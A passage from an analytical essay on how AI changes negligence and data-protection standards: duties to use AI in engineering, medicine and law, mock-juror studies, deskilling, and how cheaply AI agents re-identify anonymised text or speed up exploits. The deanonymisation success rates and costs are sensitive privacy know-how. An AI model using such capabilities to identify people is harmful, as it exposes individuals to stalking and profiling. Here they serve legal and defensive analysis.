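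Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute meant to restore the old rule. It requires plaintiffs to prove that the defendant failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". The court held in 1979 that the statute had not overruled *Helling*, and the Supreme Court of Washington confirmed in *Harris v. Robert C. Groth, M.D., Inc., P.S.* (1983) that the state's standard was reasonable prudence. The statute's wording left some room for this, since a profession can possess learning that its members do not routinely use. According to the law firm Brandon J. Broderick, other states have not followed *Helling*, and Washington now treats it as exceptional. *Helling* is a poor foundation for a general duty to use AI, though this does not settle how far doctors and lawyers may still rely on what their peers do.

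### From "better on average" to "negligent not to use it"

Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that, in English law, it isn't necessarily negligent to go without an AI tool that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Even if the tool did better than experts in tests, the post argues, the defendant may not have known enough for a court to find it unreasonable to leave the tool unused or disregard its answer. The post thus rejects the usual argument for a duty to use AI, which is that anyone who does without a more accurate tool exposes others to an avoidable risk.

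An AI checker can be more reliable than people on average but less reliable on the kind of case in dispute. Suppose the checker and human reviewers each examine the same 10,000 drawings, and the checker gets 400 wrong while the reviewers get 600 wrong. But 500 of the drawings are of old buildings, and of these the checker gets 100 wrong and the reviewers only 40. A client with an old building can't complain that the company relied on people. If nobody has broken down the results by type of building, the argument is less clear. The company can say that it had no reason to trust the tool on this building, and the client can reply that the average was the best information anyone had. I think the client has the stronger argument if the tool only flags drawings for a second look, since a wrong flag costs $300. Requiring the company to replace its engineer's judgement with the tool's result is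 much harder to justify.

Access also varies. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says any standard of care that includes AI is uncertain partly because adoption, resources and support differ. These differences can affect B. If installing the checker and training staff costs $20,000 a year, a company with 20,000 drawings pays an extra $1 for each, while one with 1,000 pays an extra $20. With one false alarm in 20, B is $20 for the large company and $39 for the small one, so only the large one has to use the checker. The small company may not be able to use a free public chatbot instead if its drawings are confidential.

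Someone also has to verify the tool's output. If an engineer whose time costs $240 an hour spends two minutes on each result, that adds $8 a drawing, and the large company's B rises from $20 to $28, so the check is no longer worth its cost. An engineer can quickly confirm an alert that a particular beam is too thin, but can confirm "no problems found" only by redoing the review. A tool that adds alerts to an existing review is therefore easier to justify under the formula than one meant to replace the review.

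A company that should have used the tool is still not liable if using it would not have prevented the loss. The evidence on this was unusually good in *The T.J. Hooper*. Four other tows had put in to the anchorage after receiving an earlier and milder forecast, and the master of one of the two tugs said he would have done the same if he had heard the evening report. With AI, a plaintiff may have to show both that the tool would have flagged the mistake and that someone would have acted on the flag. Running an archived version of the tool on the original drawing could help show the first. Hindsight is less of a problem here than in patent cases, because the drawing does not reveal the answer. But if staff were used to false alarms, the company can plausibly argue that they would have dismissed this warning too.

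A company can clearly breach its duty under the Hand formula and still defeat every claim on causation. Suppose mistakes cause a $50,000 loss in one drawing in 800, and the AI check catches 40% of them. It then prevents a loss in one drawing in 2,000, as before. If it costs $4 and raises few false alarms, the company ought to run it. But in each client's case, there is a 60% chance that the check would have missed the mistake. Without better evidence about the particular drawing, no client can show that the check would probably have prevented the loss, so every claim fails unless the court is willing to compensate for a lost chance. The company would then have little financial reason to run the check.

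### What courts and lawyers have said so far

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a defendant was negligent for failing to use AI. The closest to an authoritative answer is a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body whose earlier statements English judges have adopted. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce concluded that existing English law allows such claims. It treats AI like any other tool, so the test is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism should have used it in that context. The taskforce gives the example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

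The taskforce would settle the matter using guidance from professional bodies and expert evidence of what competent professionals do. This gives custom more weight than Hand gave it in *The T.J. Hooper*, and makes an early ruling against a whole profession unlikely. The taskforce also said that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent, and that putting confidential information into an insecure system is highly likely to breach their duty to the client. So anyone who adopts AI to avoid one negligence claim also has to spend money on oversight and secure systems to avoid others.

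*What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) describes an emerging duty to *consider* AI, which is more modest than a duty to use it. A company that tested the $4 check, found one false alarm in 10 and recorded why it left the check out would have a good defence. A company that had never looked into the check would have to work out the costs and benefits after the loss.

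The lack of rulings may be partly due to delay. Courts often resolve negligence cases years after the events, as Corporate Compliance Insights points out, so the first decisions may well concern tools from 2023 or 2024. If a court finds that it was reasonable not to use one of those tools, that would be weak evidence that not using one is reasonable in 2026, when the tools are better and more people have them.

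## Doctors and lawyers: standards set by what peers do

Following custom protects doctors and lawyers more than it protected the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. A judge may feel able to decide whether a tug needs a radio but be much less sure whether a surgeon should have operated, so the judge asks what competent surgeons do. If most of them begin to work with AI, the standard can change without a judge deciding that it should.

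### How peers set the standard

Under the traditional US rule, a patient must show that the doctor departed from the accepted practices of an average, competent physician in the same field and in similar circumstances. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) explains that what such a physician would have done is a question of fact, and that the parties usually call expert witnesses to answer it. The usual justification for the rule is that lay jurors can hardly evaluate a professional's methods from scratch, but can say whether those methods matched standard practice. Peters (2024) quotes this reasoning from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs.

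English law gives doctors even more room. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints. Doctors disagreed about whether to use them, and the hospital won. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that courts have used this requirement against doctors who left available diagnostic technology unused, in cases where serious harm was unlikely but the decision not to refer the patient was still indefensible.

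Guidelines often carry more weight in English courts than any single expert's opinion. A doctor who followed guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments and devices, has strong evidence of reasonable practice, while a doctor who departed from it has to explain why.

US law has been moving away from custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a new standard for medical malpractice. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and US courts often follow its restatements. UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1* describes the new standard as a "reasonable physician" standard that custom informs but does not determine. According to the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), a jury may find that a customary practice falls short of contemporary standards, and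 the restatement endorses evidence-based guidelines. States can adopt the change or ignore it, and for now many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

Doctors can meet the new standard without excelling. The medical reference service epocrates notes that a physician with less than median skill may still count as competent. So if ordinary care comes to include AI, a doctor isn't negligent just because she uses it a little worse than most of her colleagues.

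### From optional to expected to required

Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding on brain scans. In its first year, one hospital in twenty uses it. If a radiologist working without it misses a bleed, she can show that nearly all her peers work without it too, so the software is optional. Three years later, NICE recommends it for emergency scans. She may still work without it, but she has to explain why. After six years, almost every emergency department has it, and no expert can give the court a good reason for working without it. She can no longer rely on *Bolam* as a defence, so the software is required.

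In England, the software could take a long time to go from expected to required. Even if 80% of radiologists used it, the other 20% might still count as a responsible body of opinion with a logical reason for not using it, such as too many false alarms. A US jury following the new restatement could find the software necessary even while most radiologists still worked without it.

Berz argues that doctors should be expected to use an AI tool once regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its intended use, training data and limits to judge when it applies. A doctor who then doesn't use the tool should have to explain why. Good reasons may include that the tool was unavailable, the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or the patient refused, but general unease about AI would not be enough. As use spreads, professional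 custom can replace formal endorsement as the basis for expecting doctors to use the tool.

This puts much of the responsibility on institutions, which seems right for hospital medicine. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for deploying an AI system, 20 of which it considers legally necessary. An individual radiologist who is impressed by a journal article cannot work through those steps in an afternoon. But endorsement can lag far behind the evidence, and a patient harmed in the meantime may have no claim.

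### Whether the more accurate machine becomes the standard

Froomkin and colleagues expect greater accuracy alone to change the standard of care. If a diagnostic system made significantly fewer errors of one kind than doctors do and no more of the other, or fewer of both, they argue that malpractice law would require its use. Hospitals and insurers would also insist on it, because anyone who went without it would risk liability after a bad outcome. If a doctor and a machine together did better than the machine alone, the standard would be to use both, unless that cost too much. Once the machine did as well by itself, a doctor would no longer be required.

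Berz replies, as in her Oxford Law Blogs post, that better average results don't settle what a reasonable doctor should have done. Her article adds evidence that models fail outside the conditions they were trained for, citing research in which AI models used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She also argues that a system which beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor being sued.

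That last argument is weaker than it looks. Negligence law holds everyone to a common standard, as Berz herself explains, so a poor diagnostician can't defend herself by saying that nobody had compared the machine with her. The argument could help an outstanding diagnostician, who would have good reason to trust her own judgment.

Her objection to opaque systems is stronger, though it depends on current regulation. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials because they can trust that the drugs have met clear standards of safety and efficacy. Berz thinks approval of an AI device does not yet give them comparable assurance. If it did, much of her disagreement with Froomkin and colleagues would disappear, because a well-tested tool would soon gain the endorsement she asks for.

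They would still disagree about a tool that is reliably better but can't give reasons for its recommendations. Berz would not require a doctor to follow a recommendation whose reasons she cannot examine. Froomkin and colleagues think a doctor who overrules a clearly better machine takes a "terrible malpractice risk", whether or not the machine gives reasons. Much may depend on what the doctor would have to do, since an unexplained alert is reason enough to look at a scan again but a poor reason to start chemotherapy.

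### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Some experiments suggest that the risk is real. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who was treated too late and died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

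In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. That fell to 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. When both had missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong (its false omission rate), only a third sided with the patient.

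Error rates matter because jurors see only the cases that went wrong. Berz gives a textbook example in which 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram catches 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, the test flags nine who have cancer and about 89 who don't. If an AI system had the same error rates, a radiologist who dismissed one of its flags would usually be right, but only patients whose cancer she had missed would sue her.

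Hospitals may be able to reduce the penalty for missing what AI caught by having radiologists read each scan first without AI and then again with it. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result on screen, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The second reading had not prevented the harm, so participants were presumably giving the radiologist credit for taking care or for forming an independent opinion.

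A larger trial looked at treatment instead of diagnosis. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave participants the case of Ella, an ovarian cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's usual AI system, which recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dosage, and had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The 1,202 American laypeople gave these average ratings:

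| Dosage Ella received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement with the doctor added 0.42 points whichever dosage she chose, and giving the standard dosage added 0.29. The two effects are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but it is striking that the AI's opinion counted for about as much as ordinary medical practice. The pattern matches that of an earlier experiment with 2,000 Americans, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

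The trial also included 248 German physicians. Their views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The physicians too thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice (6.03) than to reject it (5.31), and they rated a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice about as highly as one who accepted standard advice. If court experts think the same way, a recommendation from the hospital's AI could give doctors some of the protection that custom gives them now.

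These findings don't predict a verdict, because the participants read a short description and gave an opinion, whereas real jurors hear experts argue over the standard and then have to persuade one another. Tacconelli and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024, before most patients or doctors had much experience of capable AI. They also described the system as one the hospital used routinely, so the results are weak evidence about a doctor who consults a public chatbot on her phone. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), thinks the safest use of AI for now is to confirm a doctor's judgement, though jurors may come to see following the AI as the reasonable choice.

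### The UK taskforce's statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that failing to use AI can be negligent. Its July 2026 statement describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", as quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes two more of the taskforce's examples of failing to use AI, besides the solicitor who never suggests AI-assisted document review. One is a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at identifying tumours and available at a reasonable cost. The other is an auditor who does not use a system that could detect fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which people could not practically review one by one.

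The auditor's position is the hardest to defend, because the alternative to AI is leaving most transactions unexamined. The solicitor only has to raise the option with the client, although in *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the firm's Caroline Hearn thinks that failing to use AI in document review could itself lead to claims. The radiologist's case is closer to the dispute between Berz and Froomkin. The taskforce assumes in its example that the system is highly effective and reasonably priced, but Clyde & Co expects *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to remain central. A radiologist could still defend herself by showing that responsible colleagues also worked without the system and had a logical reason for doing so.

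Professionals who use AI have to investigate a system before relying on it, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They must make sure someone has tested it for the task and be able to explain to clients, at least broadly, how it works. Legal Futures quotes the taskforce's view that oversight may require a professional to identify errors and biases in the system. A professional who doesn't understand the tool will find it hard to show that she used it with reasonable skill.

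The final version also deals with hospitals in a way the consultation draft did not. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), an NHS trust owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, so it can't escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. It may be able to recover some of the money from the developer afterwards. On causation, the taskforce suggests that experts could rerun prompts and vary the scenario to find out why a system produced its answer. But Clyde & Co warns that claimants may struggle to reconstruct what proper use of the AI would have produced.

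The statement does not bind any court, but it will probably influence judges, who have few decided cases to go on.

### Lawyers: competence, checking and fees

US lawyers' explicit duty to keep up with technology predates generative AI. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most states adopt in some form. Since 2012, the official comment on competence has told lawyers to keep abreast of "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Lawyers who breach their state's rules can be disciplined even if no client loses money. In a malpractice suit, where the client must prove a loss, the rules can also serve as evidence of what competent lawyers do.

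The ABA applied this duty to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512*, issued in July 2024. Lawyers must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of the particular tool they use, but need not become experts. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. They need a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a system that learns from what users enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

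The ABA did not require lawyers to use AI, though it thought they might conceivably need it eventually to do some tasks competently. In the meantime, it said, they should know enough about the relevant tools to make an informed choice about whether to use them. This is an early form of the duty to consider AI that commercial lawyers now describe.

Courts have since concentrated on whether AI material was checked, and the Tacoma ruling on invented citations is one of many examples. In the English case of *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court warned that lawyers who put unverified AI material before a court could face contempt proceedings or a criminal investigation. The law firm Irwin Mitchell reads the judgment as suggesting that a failure to verify may also support a negligence claim. Gatehouse Chambers recounts a 2026 Upper Tribunal case in which an immigration adviser first denied using AI,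 then accepted that a fictitious case might have come from Google's AI-assisted search. He may not have known that he was using AI, so the only workable rule is to check every citation, whatever its source.

A California appeals court extended some of this expectation to opposing counsel. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), it fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations, but declined to make him pay his opponents' legal fees because their lawyers had not noticed the inventions either.

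AI also changes what lawyers may charge. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for time actually spent, including the time spent giving an AI tool the facts for a pleading and reviewing the draft. If a pleading that used to take five hours at $400 an hour now takes 15 minutes of instructions and an hour and three-quarters of review, the bill falls from $2,000 to $800. Lawyers generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool they will also use for other clients.

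The ABA went further, saying that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee with AI as without it if the AI makes the work much faster. The Virginia State Bar later took a more permissive view in Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, reasoning that time is only one measure of what a lawyer's work is worth. That view seems better when the client agreed to pay for a result and got it.

A lawyer who drafts a pleading without AI and bills $2,000 for the five hours it took hasn't padded the bill. But the model rules judge a fee partly by the labour required and by what others in the area customarily charge. If competitors charge $800 for an equally good pleading, the client has a fair argument that $2,000 is unreasonable. Price could therefore push lawyers towards AI well before malpractice law does.

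### Whether aided professionals can still catch the AI's errors

These duties of oversight depend on the professional being able to recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. For examinations done without AI, they compared the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

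The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The authors suggest that working with AI had made the doctors less attentive or less motivated when they worked without it.

The study is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could explain some of the drop. For example, the centres became much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Even with AI, the detection rate was only about 25%, which is below the earlier rate without it. Unless the AI didn't help or did harm, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. The true fall could also plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.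 Three months with experienced doctors can't show what happens to trainees who never learn to work without AI.

If the effect is real, it exposes a problem with judging practitioners against their peers. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 23% of patients when the AI is switched off. She would look poor compared with her colleagues before the AI arrived, but ordinary compared with the same colleagues a few months later. An expert witness who accurately described current practice would describe a lower standard of unaided care, even though nobody had decided to lower it.

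Lawyers can check AI output more easily than doctors can, at least for invented citations. Checking an AI's reading of a scan often takes the same skill that the AI has replaced. But anyone who can use a legal database can find out whether a case exists, and this will remain true however much lawyers rely on AI for drafting. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes more skill.

Doctors need such skill to catch AI errors, as a case mentioned by Froomkin and colleagues shows. A neural network trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk of dying and could be treated as outpatients. These patients had survived because doctors put them straight into intensive care. A doctor who had treated such patients would spot the mistake at once, but one who had only read the network's predictions might not. Froomkin and colleagues also worry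 about a "diagnostic monoculture", in which AI produces most of the diagnoses that later systems learn from, and too few people can still notice a persistent error.

They propose writing meaningful human participation into the standard of care, even if it costs more. A law could require this, but a doctor who spends all day approving the AI's results isn't participating meaningfully. Having radiologists read the scan first without AI, as in the mock-juror experiment, is more promising. It gives them regular practice and leaves a record of their judgment before they saw the AI's result. It also uses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so hospitals might reasonably do it for only a sample of scans.

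A standard based on aided peers can therefore require people to be able to catch errors, but only if someone separately sets and tests the unaided skill this takes. Under the new US restatement, a jury could in principle find that a whole profession had let its skills decline too far. It would be harsh to blame a young radiologist for this if their training never included reading scans unaided. Hospitals and licensing bodies are better placed to address the decline, and the UK taskforce's position on NHS trusts already gives hospitals a reason to do so.

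Otherwise, patients may bear more of the losses from AI mistakes. If no competent colleague would have caught the AI's mistake, the doctor who relied on it was not negligent. English law's strict liability for defective products would not help much either, because the taskforce thinks it is unlikely to cover software that is not built into a physical device. The patient would have to prove fault by the hospital or the developer.

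## Data protection and security: standards that assume an ordinarily skilled attacker

Data protection law also uses a reference person, in this case an attacker. A charity that wants to publish interviews without treating them as personal data must first ask whether someone could identify the speakers. Organisations that run computer systems must similarly ask whether someone could break in. In both cases, the more an ordinarily skilled attacker can do, the more care the organisation must take.

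### The motivated intruder

UK organisations test anonymised data against a "motivated intruder", someone who wants to identify a person in the data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, describes the intruder in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and knows how to investigate, for example by questioning people who may know more. They could be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher trying to show that the anonymisation is weak.

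The basic version of the test assumes an intruder who has no specialist knowledge and commits no crime, but the ICO tells organisations to consider both possibilities when the data are valuable enough, as financial records may be. Organisations can ignore purely theoretical ways of identifying people. A lucky guess doesn't count either, because the intruder must be able to tell with some certainty whose record it is.

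The ICO's list of obvious sources includes generative AI chatbots, alongside church records and the electoral roll, so the motivated intruder already uses AI. Patent offices have yet to decide whether the skilled person does. But the ICO's guidance doesn't specify how capable the intruder's AI is. A chatbot that answers a few questions about a name adds little to a search engine, but an agent that searches and cross-checks by itself works more like a hired investigator.

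### Means reasonably likely to be used

The motivated intruder helps organisations apply a broader test that UK and EU law share. Data are personal if someone could identify the individual by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, the time required and the technology available when the data are processed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, explained this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026. Under the draft, a method doesn't count if it is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or is prohibited by a law that actually restrains the people concerned. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

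Suppose a charity published 200 interviews in 2019 with the names removed. An investigator would have needed ten hours to identify each speaker, which at £40 an hour comes to £80,000 for all 200, and nobody would have paid that. By 2026 an AI agent can attempt each interview for £3, or £600 in total. If it succeeds with one speaker in ten, an intruder pays £30 for each person identified. The charity can no longer say that identification would take disproportionate effort, even though the interviews haven't changed. According to the EDPB, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so the 20 identifiable speakers make the whole collection personal data unless the charity handles their interviews separately.

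The charity would then need a legal basis for keeping the interviews, and people who had downloaded copies might need one too. It could take the file off its website but could hardly retrieve the copies. Unlike a patent application, which is judged as of a fixed date, anonymised data are judged by the technology available each time someone processes them.

In its draft, the EDPB doesn't expect organisations that properly assessed their data under its predecessor's 2014 guidance to repeat the assessment just because new guidelines have come out. But it holds them accountable if the data have since become identifiable, and it calls periodic reassessment good practice. An organisation that never reassesses its data is therefore taking a risk, particularly if the data consist of free text.

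AI also narrows the differences in skill between people who hold the same data. Under EU case law, a dataset can be personal for a hospital that keeps the key to it and anonymous for an institute that doesn't. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Deja vu in data protection*, quotes a proposed provision that would put this into legislation, so that information would not be personal for an entity that could not itself identify anyone. But the EDPB gives the example of a company that lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, and counts that technique as one of the company's own means. If anyone can hire an AI agent for a few pounds, fewer holders can claim to lack the skill, though they could still claim to lack the additional data that the agent would need.

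### How well AI identifies people

The £3 in the charity example is realistic. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost at most about $6.

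Lermen and colleagues argue that a good investigator would recognise the same clues, so the agent didn't necessarily exceed human skill. But it made the work cheap, which is enough to change the result of a legal test that depends on time, cost and labour.

The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. Interviews that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025, with identifying details partly redacted, are a more realistic target. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists, but they had no answer key and judged the matches themselves. Both studies selected scientists who had talked about their research. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen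 and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other jobs, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so that they could check the models' guesses. The five best model set-ups, two of which used open-weight models, correctly identified 47% to 48% of the people. Six of the set-ups were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence, so an intruder could discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only the confident ones. The people had all hosted public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so there was probably more about them online than about a typical hospital patient.

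AI makes the most difference with free text. In the Hacker News setting, an older matching method that needs structured data found almost nobody at 90% precision. It worked reasonably well on data that were already structured. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits the film ratings that Netflix released in 2006, a famous failure of anonymisation. When given the least information, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

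Low cost also changes who is worth investigating. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents answering intrusive questions about named, consenting volunteers matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the cost at $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the investigators. The study tested profiling, not re-identification, but the same economics apply. The risk to anonymised data is the probability that someone attempts an attack multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. Cheap agents can raise both, and an intruder can now afford to target people on whom nobody would have spent $300.

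Strong anonymisation can still protect people when attackers use language models. The European Commission has ordered Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. For *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) spent three weeks trying to find 98,501 named people in a sample of the data, using language models for much of the work. They found 93, or 0.094%, well below the 0.47% they had set as an insignificant risk. Alphabet funded the study but had no part in designing the attacks.

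d'Entremont and colleagues put the labour cost at about €105 for each confirmed match, too little to deter an attacker. But the team had submitted 1,972 suspected matches, and only Google's account records could show which were right. A real intruder would have been left with about 21 names for every confirmed one, which is closer to the ICO's educated guess than to identification. On the other hand, the team worked under restrictions that a real intruder might not face. It could not target friends or relatives, for example, and had no search logs or advertising data of its own. The 0.47% also depends on assumptions about how many teams would attack and how well contracts and audits would restrain them.

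Defenders can use language models too. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), attackers could identify between zero and seven of 53 people after AI-guided rewriting of their interviews, and the text kept roughly three-quarters of its usefulness. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, reports that hospitals can make clinical notes "very safe" by combining enough automatic detectors of identifying details. Masking names alone looks inadequate by comparison. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews whose speakers models had identified, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of cases. A careful publisher in 2026 should probably test whether a current AI agent can re-identify people in its data before releasing them.

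### How quickly to install a fix

Organisations that hold personal data must also keep intruders out. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account "the state of the art" and the cost of the measures. No list of measures can satisfy that duty permanently. The duty plainly includes installing fixes for known software flaws, and how quickly a careful organisation must install them depends on how fast attackers work.

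Suppose a manufacturer releases a fix for a flaw in a company's file server. A break-in would cost the company £400,000, and once attackers have learned to exploit the flaw, each day without the fix carries a 0.1% chance of one. If attackers need 20 days to learn, the company can test the fix and install it on day 14 without risk. If AI cuts the 20 days to two, the same schedule leaves the server exposed for 12 days, with an expected loss of £4,800. Installing the fix on day two would cost £2,500 in overtime and possible disruption. Because this is less than the expected loss, waiting until day 14 has become careless under the Hand formula from negligence law.

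The company can't treat every flaw this way. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled too. For a random flaw, the expected loss from waiting until day 14 is 1.4% of £4,800, or about £67, which doesn't justify a £2,500 emergency installation. A careful company therefore has to work out quickly which flaws attackers are likely to use, and fix those first.

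Official deadlines already reflect some of this. The UK government's Cyber Essentials certification scheme allows 14 days to install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws. A 2021 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies two weeks by default to deal with newer entries on its list of flaws known to be exploited. If attackers routinely need only two days, an organisation that meets a 14-day deadline may still fall short of reasonable care. Security agencies have also begun to press organisations to replace older encryption sooner. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, as The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

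Much of the surge in recorded flaws is good news, because when a defender finds a flaw first, the manufacturer can fix it before anyone exploits it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). But finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

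When a flaw has no fix, reasonable care may mean disconnecting the affected system or watching it more closely. Hurried fixes can break systems. The US director of national intelligence blamed them for an outage at the National Security Agency in November, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). In the file-server example, a 1% chance of an outage costing £300,000 would add £3,000 to the expected cost of installing the fix on day two, and waiting would be reasonable again. AI could reduce that cost by testing fixes faster, so reasonable care depends on the company's tools as well as the attacker's.

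### More protection even when no single tool is to blame

If a developer withdrew the model used in one of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's experiment, an intruder could switch to another set-up and identify about as many people. Each model's marginal risk, measured against the others still available, would therefore be close to zero. But the charity's speakers would still be far easier to identify than they were in 2019. The charity couldn't excuse itself by showing that no single model had much effect on the risk, because data protection law takes into account all the means an intruder is reasonably likely to use.

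Lermen and colleagues reason in both ways in the same paper. They justify publishing partly on the ground that the capabilities are already widely available, so publication adds little risk. They also argue that the total risk has grown so much that people should stop relying on pseudonyms for protection. These positions are consistent, since the first is about what one more paper adds and the second is about what intruders can now do. (The researchers nevertheless withheld their code.)

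The same problem arises with the novices described in AI companies' misuse thresholds, who can become more dangerous even if no single model adds much to their abilities. An AI company cannot fully protect the public from them by restricting its own model, especially when open-weight models are as good. Some of the protection has to come from people who control what attackers want, such as a charity that redacts its interviews again or a business that installs urgent fixes in two days instead of 14.

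## How misuse thresholds are worded: who is helped, and compared with what

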